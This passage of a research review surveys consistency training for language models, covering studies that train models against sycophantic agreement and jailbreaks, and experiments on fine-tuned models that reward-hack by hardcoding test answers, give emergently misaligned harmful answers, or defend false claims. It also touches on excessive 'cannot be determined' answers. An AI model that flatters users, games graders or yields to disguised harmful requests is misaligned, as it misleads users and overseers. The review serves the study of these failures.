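| Conditional fallacies | 84% | 98% |

The highest score among the models tested was 96.9%, from o4-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model. The tests date from April 2026, and OpenAI has released newer models since. Even without reasoning, GPT-5.4 answered both the base question and its passive version correctly in 98.7% of cases, compared with 93.8% for the contrapositive and 93.1% for double negation.

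Reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score on nested negation from 50% to 94% without changing the model's parameters, so the model could already work out most of these answers but often failed to when it had to answer immediately. This supports the access account for logical form, much as Calderon and colleagues' work did for stored facts. Gu and Chen found that prompting GPT-5.4 to think step by step did not change its overall score, so the way a model reasons seems to matter.

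The score on quantifiers fell for a different reason. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 quantifier questions, and the benchmark marked all 119 as wrong. Gu and Chen call this excessive caution, but in some cases the model and the benchmark may instead be using different rules of logic. In modern formal logic, "all unicorns have horns" does not imply that some unicorn has a horn, because there may be no unicorns. "Cannot be determined" is therefore a defensible answer when a question moves from "all" to "some" without establishing that the things it describes exist.

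## Training a model to give the same answer when misleading cues are added

A misleading cue, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably B, is added to a question without changing its wording, as a paraphrase or negation would. Models often agree with such remarks, even on questions they answer correctly without them, which researchers call sycophancy. A user's guess doesn't change the right answer, so a consistent model should answer the same way with or without it. Agreement between these two answers is another relation type, and training on it has produced the best-known evidence that consistency training can transfer.

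### Copying the answer to the clean prompt

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, tested a method they call BCT on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model that is now long out of date. It has three steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question without any cue (the clean prompt) and keep its reasoning and answer.
2. Add a remark in which the user suggests one of the options, chosen at random.
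3. Fine-tune the model to give its original reasoning and answer when it sees the question with the remark.

Nobody checks whether the original answer is right. The choice in step 2 is random, so the user's suggestion is sometimes correct and the model can't succeed by always rejecting it. The researchers used 10,000 such examples, half of them without the reasoning, and added 10,000 ordinary instructions to preserve the model's other abilities.

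Unlike the paraphrase loss in the BERT experiment, BCT specifies in advance that the answer given with the cue has to change. This is "B copies A" in the earlier ten-question example, where form A is the question on its own. The targets are also fixed and differ from question to question, which makes collapse less likely than with the paraphrase loss alone. But if the model's answer without the cue is wrong, BCT trains the model to give the same wrong answer with the cue. On Chua and colleagues' test questions, the original model was right 62.9% of the time without a cue, so a model that copied those answers perfectly would still get about 37% wrong.

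### New cues and new tasks

The researchers measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when a cue pointed to it than when there was no cue. For two cues ("Are you sure?" and the order of the options), they instead counted how often the model changed its answer. The table gives the results in percentage points. The self-training column gives results for a model trained on its own answers to clean prompts, a control like the one Li and colleagues used.

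| Cue | Original model | Self-training | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests a wrong answer (trained) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Model has to explain a wrong answer presented as its own | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| Prompt includes the same question with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Prompt includes an argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Black square marks right answers in the examples, then a wrong one | 52 | 34 | 21 |
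| In the examples, good bets always win and bad bets always lose | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| Prompt includes an irrelevant fact about one option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| The two options swap places | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight untrained cues | 43 | 38 | 27 |

BCT reduced the effect of the trained cue by 86% and the effect of the untrained cues by an average of 37%, compared with 12% for self-training. None of the test questions came from the training datasets, so the effect transferred to new cues and new tasks at the same time. The black squares result is especially interesting because the misleading cue in that test is a pattern the model picks up from the examples, not a suggested answer.

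The training transferred weakly to two cues, an argument for a wrong answer and a swap in the positions of two options. Chua and colleagues suggest that the argument leads the model to copy faulty steps of reasoning, whereas most of the other cues draw it towards a particular option. Swapping the options adds no text for the model to learn to ignore. When the researchers trained on a single version of the user's suggestion instead of many, the average reduction on untrained cues fell from 37% to 20%.

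The training had small drawbacks. Accuracy on questions without misleading cues fell from 62.9% to 61.5%, but self-training without the cues lowered it to 61.1%, so practice with the cues was probably not the cause. On tasks that required the model to repeat a user's mistake, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%. The model may have become more likely to ignore parts of the prompt that it should have followed.

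Chua and colleagues also tested whether the training made answers more consistent across paraphrases, which few other studies of consistency training have done. They wrote ten paraphrases of each of 600 questions and measured how widely the model's answers varied, using entropy, which is zero when all ten answers match. Entropy was 1.01 bits for the original model and 1.10 after either BCT or self-training, so BCT did not improve consistency across paraphrases. GPT-4 scored 0.76, which shows that improvement was possible. The training seems to have taught the model to resist several kinds of misleading material, but not to give consistent answers in general.

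### Matching internal states instead of outputs

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared BCT with activation consistency training (ACT), which trains the model's internal states on the prompt instead of its answer. The loss is

L = average over t and l of ‖h(t, l) − h₀(t, l)‖²

Here h(t, l) is the list of numbers the model computes at text position t and layer l when the prompt contains the cue. The list h₀(t, l) is what the model computed for the clean prompt before training, and it stays fixed. The loss is the average squared distance between the two.

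In one prompt, the user says "I like answer A, but what do you think?" and then asks what 2+2 is. The versions with and without this remark share only the question and its options at the end, so ACT matches the model's states only over that part. Irpan and colleagues found that training became unstable when they tried to match every position.

They had first checked whether matching internal states would help. Without training the small model Gemma 2 2B, they ran it on prompts with a cue and overwrote its internal states with those from the clean prompts. The model then avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. Overwriting the states in a single layer raised the figure only to 65%.

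They then trained four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. BCT and ACT reduced sycophancy about equally well, though ACT tended to reduce it slightly more and BCT tended to do slightly more for accuracy on ordinary questions. They also tested jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request, for example as role-play, so that the model complies when it would normally refuse. Both methods made the models more resistant to jailbreaks, but BCT worked better. The researchers also report evidence that the two methods change a model's internal workings differently, so a model can apparently become less sycophantic without the internal match that ACT trains.

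Matching internal states does not in itself correct a belief, because the target states come from the same model before training. If the model represented a false answer as true on the clean prompt, ACT trains it to do the same on the prompt with the cue.

ACT could still make a belief more stable. A user's remark may change which answer the model represents as true. If ACT removes that change, the model comes closer to meeting Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence condition, under which a belief should not shift when only the wording around it does. But the remark may instead change only what the model is disposed to say, as when a person agrees out of politeness. In that case the belief was already stable, and ACT has changed only how the model expresses it.

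The loss can't distinguish between these cases because it treats every difference in the internal states alike, whether the difference concerns the truth of an answer, the user's opinion or the style of the prompt. The average distance could also be small even when the few numbers that matter most differ. Since ACT matches only the shared ending of the prompts, the model can still use the cue when it writes its answer.

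Accuracy on ordinary questions sometimes rose after ACT, although the training included no answers. Copying alone does not easily explain this. Irpan and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to concentrate on relevant facts, or that the training may just have prepared it for multiple-choice questions.

### Models that already misbehave

BCT and ACT work well when the model's behaviour on the clean prompt is good. Africa and Mani examined what consistency training does to models whose usual behaviour is bad. They fine-tuned open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to produce 108 models, each with one of four kinds of misbehaviour:

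- **Reward hacking**: the model exploits flaws in the way a task is graded, for example by writing code that contains the expected answers to the tests.
- **Emergent misalignment**: after training on risky financial advice, the model also gives harmful answers on other subjects.
- **Spurious correlation**: the model rates a restaurant review as positive because it mentions "ambiance".
- **Sycophancy**: the model confirms a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem, having trained on examples in which the user was always right.

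They then applied seven consistency training methods. Two were versions of BCT and ACT. In the other five, the model wrote its own training answers. Self-confidence kept the most probable of three answers, and diverse decoding had a separate model choose among answers generated in three different ways. Multi-view consistency kept an answer only if it matched the model's answer in at least one other format. In self-refinement, the model revised its own draft, and in self-rewarding, it attached its own score to each answer.

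The table shows how often the rate of each misbehaviour fell, and its average change in percentage points for models with 7 to 20 billion parameters.

| Misbehaviour | Runs in which it fell | Five answer-writing methods | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 111 of 175 | −9.1 | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 115 of 160 | −1.8 | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Spurious correlation | 86 of 173 | −0.3 | +9.5 | −13.2 |
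| Sycophancy | 43 of 174 | +4.2 | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Reward hacking and emergent misalignment mostly fell, sycophancy mostly rose, and spurious correlation showed no overall trend. ACT and BCT had large effects, but in one of the paper's tables, the models trained with them averaged only 28% and 26% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. Models trained with the other methods scored about 52%. These scores are hard to reconcile with a second table, but if they are right, ACT and BCT may have reduced reward hacking partly by damaging the models' ability to do anything complicated.

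The rise in sycophancy is the opposite of what Chua, Irpan and their colleagues found. Africa and Mani explain that their models were already sycophantic, so the answers used as training targets often were too. This makes sense for the five answer-writing methods but is less convincing for BCT and ACT, because the clean prompt in the paper's example just asks for the greatest common divisor of two numbers and contains no user's answer for the model to agree with. General damage to the models could also explain the rise.

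The results also depended on the starting model. With the five answer-writing methods, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B but hardly changed in the version that Meta had trained to follow instructions. With two 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking rose in all ten runs, by an average of 23 points, while emergent misalignment fell in all ten. Ten runs are too few to establish a rule about size, but they show that results from smaller models may not apply to larger ones.

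### Choosing the highest-scoring answer

Some of these methods generate several answers to a prompt, score them and train on the best. Africa and Mani prove that if higher-scoring answers are at least as likely to misbehave as lower-scoring ones, the highest-scoring of k independent answers misbehaves at least as often as a single random answer, and its rate of misbehaviour never falls as k grows. If higher-scoring answers are no more likely to misbehave than lower-scoring ones, selection has the opposite effect.

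In a hypothetical example, half of a model's answers get a high score and half get a low score. If the highest-scoring of three answers is selected, the chance that it has a low score is (1/2)³ = 1/8, because all three must have low scores. The selected answer therefore has a high score 7/8 of the time. If 60% of high-scoring answers and 20% of low-scoring answers are sycophantic, the selected answer is sycophantic with probability 7/8 × 0.6 + 1/8 × 0.2 = 0.55, compared with 0.40 for a single random answer. The table shows two other cases.

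| Sycophantic among low-scoring answers | Sycophantic among high-scoring answers | One random answer | Best of 3 | Best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 40% | 55% | 60% |
| 60% | 20% | 40% | 25% | 20% |
| 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The same argument applies to any yes-or-no property of an answer, including whether it is false. Selecting the most confident answer improves the training data if the model's confident answers are right more often than its less confident ones, but it adds more misconceptions to the data if the model tends to be confident about them.

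In Africa and Mani's experiments, however, selection was not the main cause of the changes. The probability of misbehaviour usually varied by less than ten percentage points between low and high scores, so most cases resembled the bottom row of the table. The training still changed the models' behaviour a lot. For three methods on Llama 3.1 8B, reward hacking fell 1.5 to 3 times as much when the model generated one answer per prompt as when it chose among sixteen.

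In a further test on four models, the researchers dropped selection and fine-tuned each model on its own most likely answer to every prompt. Reward hacking fell by 7.1 points, close to the average fall of 9.1 points for the five answer-writing methods. Much of that average effect therefore seems to come from training on the model's own outputs. Diverse decoding was an exception, reducing reward hacking by 27.7 points.

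Sycophancy fell by 0.7 points on average when the models trained on their own unselected answers, but rose by 4.2 to 7.8 points with four of the five answer-writing methods. This suggests that selecting or revising answers strengthens sycophancy, though only one of the four methods differed significantly from training on unselected answers. Most of the methods also sampled their answers with some randomness, which may explain part of the difference.

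Training on unselected answers can also improve accuracy. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Model Can Help Itself*, trained models on their own solutions to mathematics problems without checking any of them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's first-attempt accuracy rose from 22.7% to 39.5%, although the overall improvement was clear in only two of the nine models tested. Without a self-training control, researchers could easily credit such a gain to a reward for agreement.

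### Stable behaviour, right or wrong

Africa and Mani propose that consistency training strengthens behaviour that is already stable and weakens behaviour that varies. Their sycophantic models followed a fixed pattern of approval and praise, while their reward-hacking models tried many different tricks. The training answers written by an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy, though agreement between two models is only indirect evidence of stability within one. The researchers suggest that larger models hack rewards more systematically, which would explain the reversal at 70 billion parameters, but they did not test this.

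If Africa and Mani are right, consistency training should affect factual mistakes in a similar way. A model that names the wrong network for *Seinfeld* in response to only one of four wordings of the question would probably stop making the error. If it names the same wrong network for all four, its answers already agree, and training would leave the mistake in place or make it harder to correct. Africa and Mani did not study factual recall directly, but Hejabi and colleagues' results on datasets with unreliable majority answers are consistent with this prediction.

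Rewarding a model for agreement among its own samples can make it stop giving good answers. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 solutions to each mathematics problem and rewarded those that reached the most common answer. With two of three training sets, the model's best accuracy on new problems roughly matched what it achieved when trained with correct answers. With the third, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, just as the reward for agreement jumped. By then the model was writing nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem. Shafayat and colleagues found that developers can avoid the collapse by stopping training early, using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), researchers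 have not yet settled when training without correct answers works.

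## Measuring whether fine-tuning changed what a model represents as true

Most studies of consistency training judge the result only by the model's answers. Truth probes offer evidence from the model's internal states, and several groups have used them, or substitutes for them, to compare models before and after fine-tuning. Very little of this fine-tuning rewarded agreement, but the results show how much answers and internal states can change independently.

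### How a truth probe works

Researchers start with statements labelled true or false, such as "Paris is the capital city of France" and "Paris is the capital city of Germany". They run each statement through the model and record its internal state at the last token, which is a list of several thousand numbers. They use the last token because only there has the model processed the whole statement. A common type of probe then estimates the probability that a statement is true as

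P(true) = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of numbers, w gives each number a weight, w·h is the weighted sum, b is a constant and σ is the logistic function. Researchers train w and b, leaving the model itself unchanged, so that true statements get high probabilities and false ones get low ones. The weights w define what they call a truth direction. To read a new statement, they run it through the model and put the resulting h into the formula.

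The result depends on which layer the states come from. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the layer where true and false statements differ most relative to the variation within each group. To check that the probes weren't creating the pattern they found, the researchers also tested them on a model with random parameters. On statements about animals, probes of Llama 3.1 8B separated true from false perfectly (an ROC score of 100). With random parameters, the scores fell to between 50 and 58, where 50 is chance.

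The pattern therefore comes from the model's training, but it may not represent truth. A probe learns whatever separates its two sets of examples. If all the examples are affirmative, the probe could learn whether two names belong together, as "Paris" and "France" do. It would then classify the false sentence "Paris is not the capital of France" as true, because the same two names appear in it.

Researchers disagree about how serious this problem is. Levinstein and Herrmann claimed, in a different paper from the one on standards for belief, that probes fail to generalise to negated statements. Bao and colleagues replied that this failure is due to the model being studied, not the probes. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes generalised on none of the topics for Llama 2 7B, four for Llama 2 13B and Llama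 3.1 8B, five for Llama 3.1 70B, and all six for the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B.

That is good evidence that the model matters, but Bao and colleagues counted any ROC score above 50 as a success, so a probe could pass when it was barely better than chance. Both sides agree that probes trained on affirmative statements are unreliable for weaker models. Many of the consistency experiments used weaker models, including BERT and Llama 2 7B.

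Rewording the questions can also make a probe fail. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes an "honesty direction" in models of up to 9 billion parameters. Its ROC score was at least 99.97 on the original questions but between 52 and 59 on paraphrased ones. Replacing individual words was enough to cause the drop. A probe like this would be useless for judging paraphrase training, because its reading could change when the model's handling of wording changed, even if what the model represents as true stayed the same.

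### Role-play, character training and emergent misalignment

The most detailed comparison of models' answers with truth probes concerns role-play. A model playing Charles Darwin in 1882 will say that light travels through a substance called the aether, as physicists of the time believed. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether such a model also represents the claim as true.

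They gave Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B 15 historical roles, ten real people and five general types such as a Victorian spiritualist, using four methods: a prompt describing the character, up to 32 biographical questions and answers in the prompt, fine-tuning on 300 answers in character, and open character training. The last trains the model to prefer answers that fit a written account of the character's outlook, then trains it on self-descriptions in character. For comparison, they fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, which produces emergent misalignment.

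The researchers trained probes on 800 true and 800 false statements and rescaled the readings so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. A shift of +0.05 means a statement's reading moved 5% of the way from the false average to the true average. They were mainly interested in claims that are false today but the character would have believed.

They also ran two behavioural tests. In both, they made the model assert a false claim, then either said "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." or asked a further question whose answer depended on the claim. The table gives Llama's results for the three kinds of fine-tuning.

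| Training | Probe shift towards true | Stood by the false claim | Reasoned from the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open character training | +0.12 to +0.20 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The probe shifts for Qwen were smaller but in the same order (+0.04, +0.09 and +0.15). Fine-tuning on answers in character changed what the models said much more than it changed the probe readings. The fine-tuned Llama identified itself as the character in 98% of responses, so failed role-play does not explain the difference. With a descriptive prompt, Llama did so every time, and Sturgeon and colleagues again found little change in its truth representation. The evidence on biographical examples is weaker because Llama adopted the role only half the time, even with 32 examples.

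Even the shallower methods had some effect on the probe's readings. Role-play lowered them for every kind of statement, including plainly true ones, but less for false claims the character would have believed than for other false claims on the same topics. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role-play selects a character the model can already represent, while emergent misalignment partly changes how the model represents the world.

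The rows of the table are not fully comparable. The emergent misalignment row measures the shift for claims that deny historical atrocities or praise those responsible for them, while the other rows measure it for outdated beliefs. The range for open character training comes from two layers and counts only how much further the outdated beliefs moved than other false claims. Its lower end comes from a layer where a probe trained on plain text did no better than chance on text in chat format, so the upper end is probably more reliable.

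The result most relevant to factual knowledge is not in the table. On ordinary facts, such as which city is a country's capital, emergent misalignment shifted Llama's probe readings by only 0.01. Yet the misaligned models defended false claims at high rates in every category, including ordinary facts. A model can therefore defend a false claim without any sign that it represents the claim as true. The same caution applies after consistency training, because a model that has learned not to change its answer will look as if it has a firm belief.

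The opposite can also happen. In another test, the researchers trained Llama on 7,049 answers in the character of the mathematician Ada Lovelace. The probe readings for her outdated beliefs rose by 0.17, but the model defended those beliefs only 3% of the time. Across individual statements in the main experiment, models in character were more likely to defend claims with higher probe readings, but the correlation was weak (0.21).

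The probe may also be measuring plausibility. Outdated beliefs averaged 0.43 on Llama's scale after fine-tuning on answers in character, a rise of 0.05. They therefore started at about 0.38, far above ordinary false statements, although Llama's pretraining data surely contained plenty of evidence against them. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

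Fine-tuning can also change the truth direction itself. The researchers compared the directions before and after training using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.97 for fine-tuning on answers in character but only 0.58 for emergent misalignment. It is sensible to use both an old probe and one retrained on the new model, because the old probe might be inaccurate on the new model, while the retrained probe might adapt to the change and fail to show it. For claims denying atrocities, the shift in Llama was +0.29 with the retrained probe and +0.48 with the old one, so the finding of a positive shift did not depend on which probe was used.

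### When a small amount of training spreads widely

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about fine-tuning on a character's words. They trained ten models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on about 340 short reactions to everyday events. The reactions in each training set all expressed the same belief about the self, such as that one is incapable, but almost never named it.

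The researchers then gave the models a questionnaire written by clinicians. Each item described a situation and offered six replies, one for each of six beliefs. The researchers took the reply the model gave the highest probability, adjusted for length, as its answer. Five of the questionnaire's eight sections asked about things the training had not covered, such as how the respondent copes or explains an event. In these sections, the share of replies expressing the trained belief rose by 14 to 24 percentage points, from an average of 17%. Training on neutral reactions to the same events did not have this effect.

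The training prompt told the models that they were an ordinary person talking to a counsellor. When the researchers removed this prompt or replaced it with a standard assistant prompt, the models kept 44 to 88% of the shift. This is much better evidence of transfer than a result obtained with the training prompt.

The training also changed how some models answered factual questions. On questions that both versions could answer, models trained to express incapability chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as models trained to express capability. Without that option, the two versions answered about the same number of questions correctly. Fine-tuning had changed whether the models gave answers they knew, with little or no change in their knowledge. Researchers studying consistency should watch for this, because a model that answers "I don't know" to every wording of a question is perfectly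 consistent.

Sturgeon and colleagues used a similar number of training examples, and both groups tested Llama 3.3 70B, so neither the amount of training nor the model explains the contrast. The kind of belief may explain it, since pretraining data contains a great deal of evidence that the aether does not exist but little about whether a particular model is capable. The two groups also measured different things. Wu and colleagues used no truth probe and did not test whether the trained beliefs survived contrary evidence. They did find a direction in the internal states that reproduced 30 to 60% of the shift in replies when added to an untrained model. This links the behaviour to the model's internal states, but not necessarily to a representation of truth.

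Some of their other results suggest that the models learned a general habit of replying more than a belief about each situation. In Llama 3.1 8B, subtracting the model's preference for each reply after a neutral opening reduced the shift to 6.1 points, and the shift no longer favoured the trained belief. On standard rating scales, training made the models' self-descriptions more positive or negative but did not separate the particular beliefs.

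Results on training models to accept false or new facts are also mixed. Slocum and colleagues found that fine-tuning on synthetic documents could produce fairly deep belief by both behavioural and internal measures. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, however, synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed a model's sentiment on directly related questions but not its behaviour on further tasks. Training on political conversations did affect a further task that measured gender bias. How far a change spreads therefore seems to depend on the content and form of the training, as well as on whether the model learned the material.

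### Keeping an unstated choice in a guessing game

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, came closer to consistency training. They showed a model ten numbers, told it to choose one secretly, and had another model try to guess it with yes-or-no questions. After each turn, they copied the dialogue and asked the model in the copy which number it had chosen, so the question did not appear in the main game.

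A model can fail at this game in two ways. It can give contradictory answers, for example by implying first that its number is below 50 and later that it is above 50. It can also switch to another number that fits all its answers so far, which the guesser won't notice.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on 1,009 dialogues without contradictions, using two losses. The first was the ordinary next-token loss on the model's replies to the side question. The second was a KL loss, which trained the model to give the ten numbers the same probabilities on every turn as it did when first asked. The table shows the results for each loss alone and for both together.

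| Training | Turns on which the chosen number changed | Games with at least one change | Games with contradictory answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Next-token loss | 31.6% | 76.2% | 14.3% |
| KL loss | 14.0% | 95.2% | 100% |
| Both losses | 14.5% | 95.2% | 95.2% |

The next-token loss made the dialogue much more consistent but barely stabilised the model's choice. The KL loss made the choice more stable, but the model still changed it at least once in nearly every game, and its answers remained contradictory. Combining the two losses gave almost the same result as the KL loss alone.

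The training data may explain why the next-token loss did so little to keep the model's choice the same. Luo and colleagues filtered out dialogues with contradictions, but not those in which the choice changed. Most models they tested changed their choice in nearly every game, so the training replies probably included many such changes for Qwen to imitate. The KL loss has a different weakness, which is that a model can reduce it by always naming the same number, even if that number contradicts its earlier answers.

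The evidence is limited. Judging by the percentages, each version of the model was probably tested on only about 21 games. The paper also defines the contradiction score inconsistently. In the text it is the share of games without violations, but in the paper's table and discussion it is the share with violations, which is how the table above uses it. If the definition in the text were right, the next-token loss would have made the dialogue worse.

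The side question measures another of the model's outputs, although the paper describes it as a probe of internal belief. The model may not have settled on any number until someone asked. The KL loss also trained the model on the same question used to test it, so the fall from 36.8% to 14.0% doesn't show that the choice became stable beyond the model's answers to that question. To test that, the researchers could have probed the model's internal states for the chosen number or checked whether its yes-or-no answers depended on that number.

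### Consistency and fact retrieval in 2024

In *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?*, Fierro, Li and Søgaard (2024) examined the internals of models that had become more consistent. They compared LLaMA-7b with ten versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. This training did not reward consistent answers, but instruction datasets often contain the same request in many wordings.

On ParaRel, the collection of phrasings from the BERT experiment, the original model had a consistency of 81.9%, and the fine-tuned versions ranged from 80.5% to 84.8%. Accuracy was 71.8% for the original and between 69.6% and 73.6% for the fine-tuned versions. Most versions became slightly more consistent, but some did not.

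Fierro and colleagues then measured two steps in retrieving a fact. In the first, the model gathers information associated with the subject. They estimated how well it did this by turning the internal state at the subject's name into a list of likely words and counting how many appeared near that name on Wikipedia. All ten fine-tuned models scored higher than the original. In the second step, the model extracts the answer. They measured how often the model's final answer was already the top word in the output of a layer's attention component, which carries information between positions in the text.

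Fine-tuned models with higher extraction rates tended to be more consistent, with correlations between 0.65 and 0.92 in layers 13 to 21. But the original model had one of the highest extraction rates and was less consistent than most of the others. Fierro and colleagues suggest that the first step limited the original model's consistency, while the second step limited the consistency of some fine-tuned models.

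This explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is correlational. The ten models differed in their training data, which could have affected extraction and consistency separately. The researchers did not change the extraction step in a single model to see whether its consistency changed. The extraction measure also counts both right and wrong answers, so a higher rate does not mean that the model retrieved more correct answers.

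### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have used truth probes before and after training a model on paraphrase or generator–validator agreement. Elazar and colleagues examined internal states only in models without consistency training, and Hejabi and colleagues did not test whether the states they compared represented the right answers. Rodriguez and colleagues, who worked on aligning generator and validator scores, treat the validator's output as the model's current belief. They define consistency using a distribution over possible beliefs that they say nobody can compute in practice.

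The closest result comes from ordinary post-training. *Represented but misread* (2026) measures how well probes and a model's answers each separate true from false negated statements about geography, using a sensitivity score that is 0 at chance. In the base version of OLMo 2 7B, the probe separated the statements perfectly (4.54), but the model's answers hardly did (0.80). Supervised fine-tuning raised the answers' score to 3.36, while the probe stayed at its ceiling. In another base model, Apertus, the answers ranked false statements above true ones until fine-tuning corrected the order.

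This result shows that fine-tuning can produce the pattern we would expect from better access to existing knowledge. However, the training did not reward agreement. The probe was also already at its ceiling, so it could not have detected any improvement in the model's knowledge. On a more varied set of facts, neither the probe nor the answers changed much.

An experiment on consistency training could start with several thousand facts on which a model contradicts itself, each phrased in many ways. For each fact, researchers would measure the gap between the probe readings for the right answer and for the model's usual wrong answer. Suppose "Seinfeld premiered on NBC" scores 0.7 and "Seinfeld premiered on ABC" scores 0.5. If training lowers both by 0.1, the gap is still 0.2 and the model favours NBC as much as before. Using the gap keeps researchers from mistaking a general shift in the readings,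 like the one that role-play caused, for a change of belief.

The researchers would then train separate copies of the model on half of the facts:

- one with a reward for agreement and no correct answers;
- one on its own answers, without selecting for agreement;
- one on correct answers;
- one on documents that plant false facts, to confirm that the probe can detect a changed belief.

For generator–validator training, they would also need the safeguard that Li and colleagues used against validators that approve everything.

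Researchers should train the probes on other facts, using affirmative and negated statements in several wordings, and test with both the original probes and ones retrained after fine-tuning. To check for the likelihood problem, they can compare the probe with the probability of each statement as ordinary text. If that probability predicts the model's answers as well as the probe does, the probe adds little. These checks matter even more for methods that match internal states directly, since the training itself could change the probe's readings.

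The researchers should also intervene on the internal states. If shifting a state along the truth direction changes the answer in form B after training but not before, the training has probably connected that form to the model's representation of the fact. They should also check whether the training did harm. When most of a model's answers about a fact are wrong but its internal state favours the right one, training towards the majority answer could leave that state unchanged or turn a correct representation into a false one.

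The experiment would need many facts because the effect may be small. Suppose the internal states favour the right answer for 70% of the facts before training and 75% after, and the probe reads each fact correctly 90% of the time. The probe would then show the right answer as favoured for 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of facts before training and 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% after. With 200 facts, the margin of error on that four-point difference could be about nine points. With 2,000 it would be about three, and testing the same facts both times should reduce it further. Repeating the measurements during training would also show whether the internal states change before the answers do, after them, or not at all.
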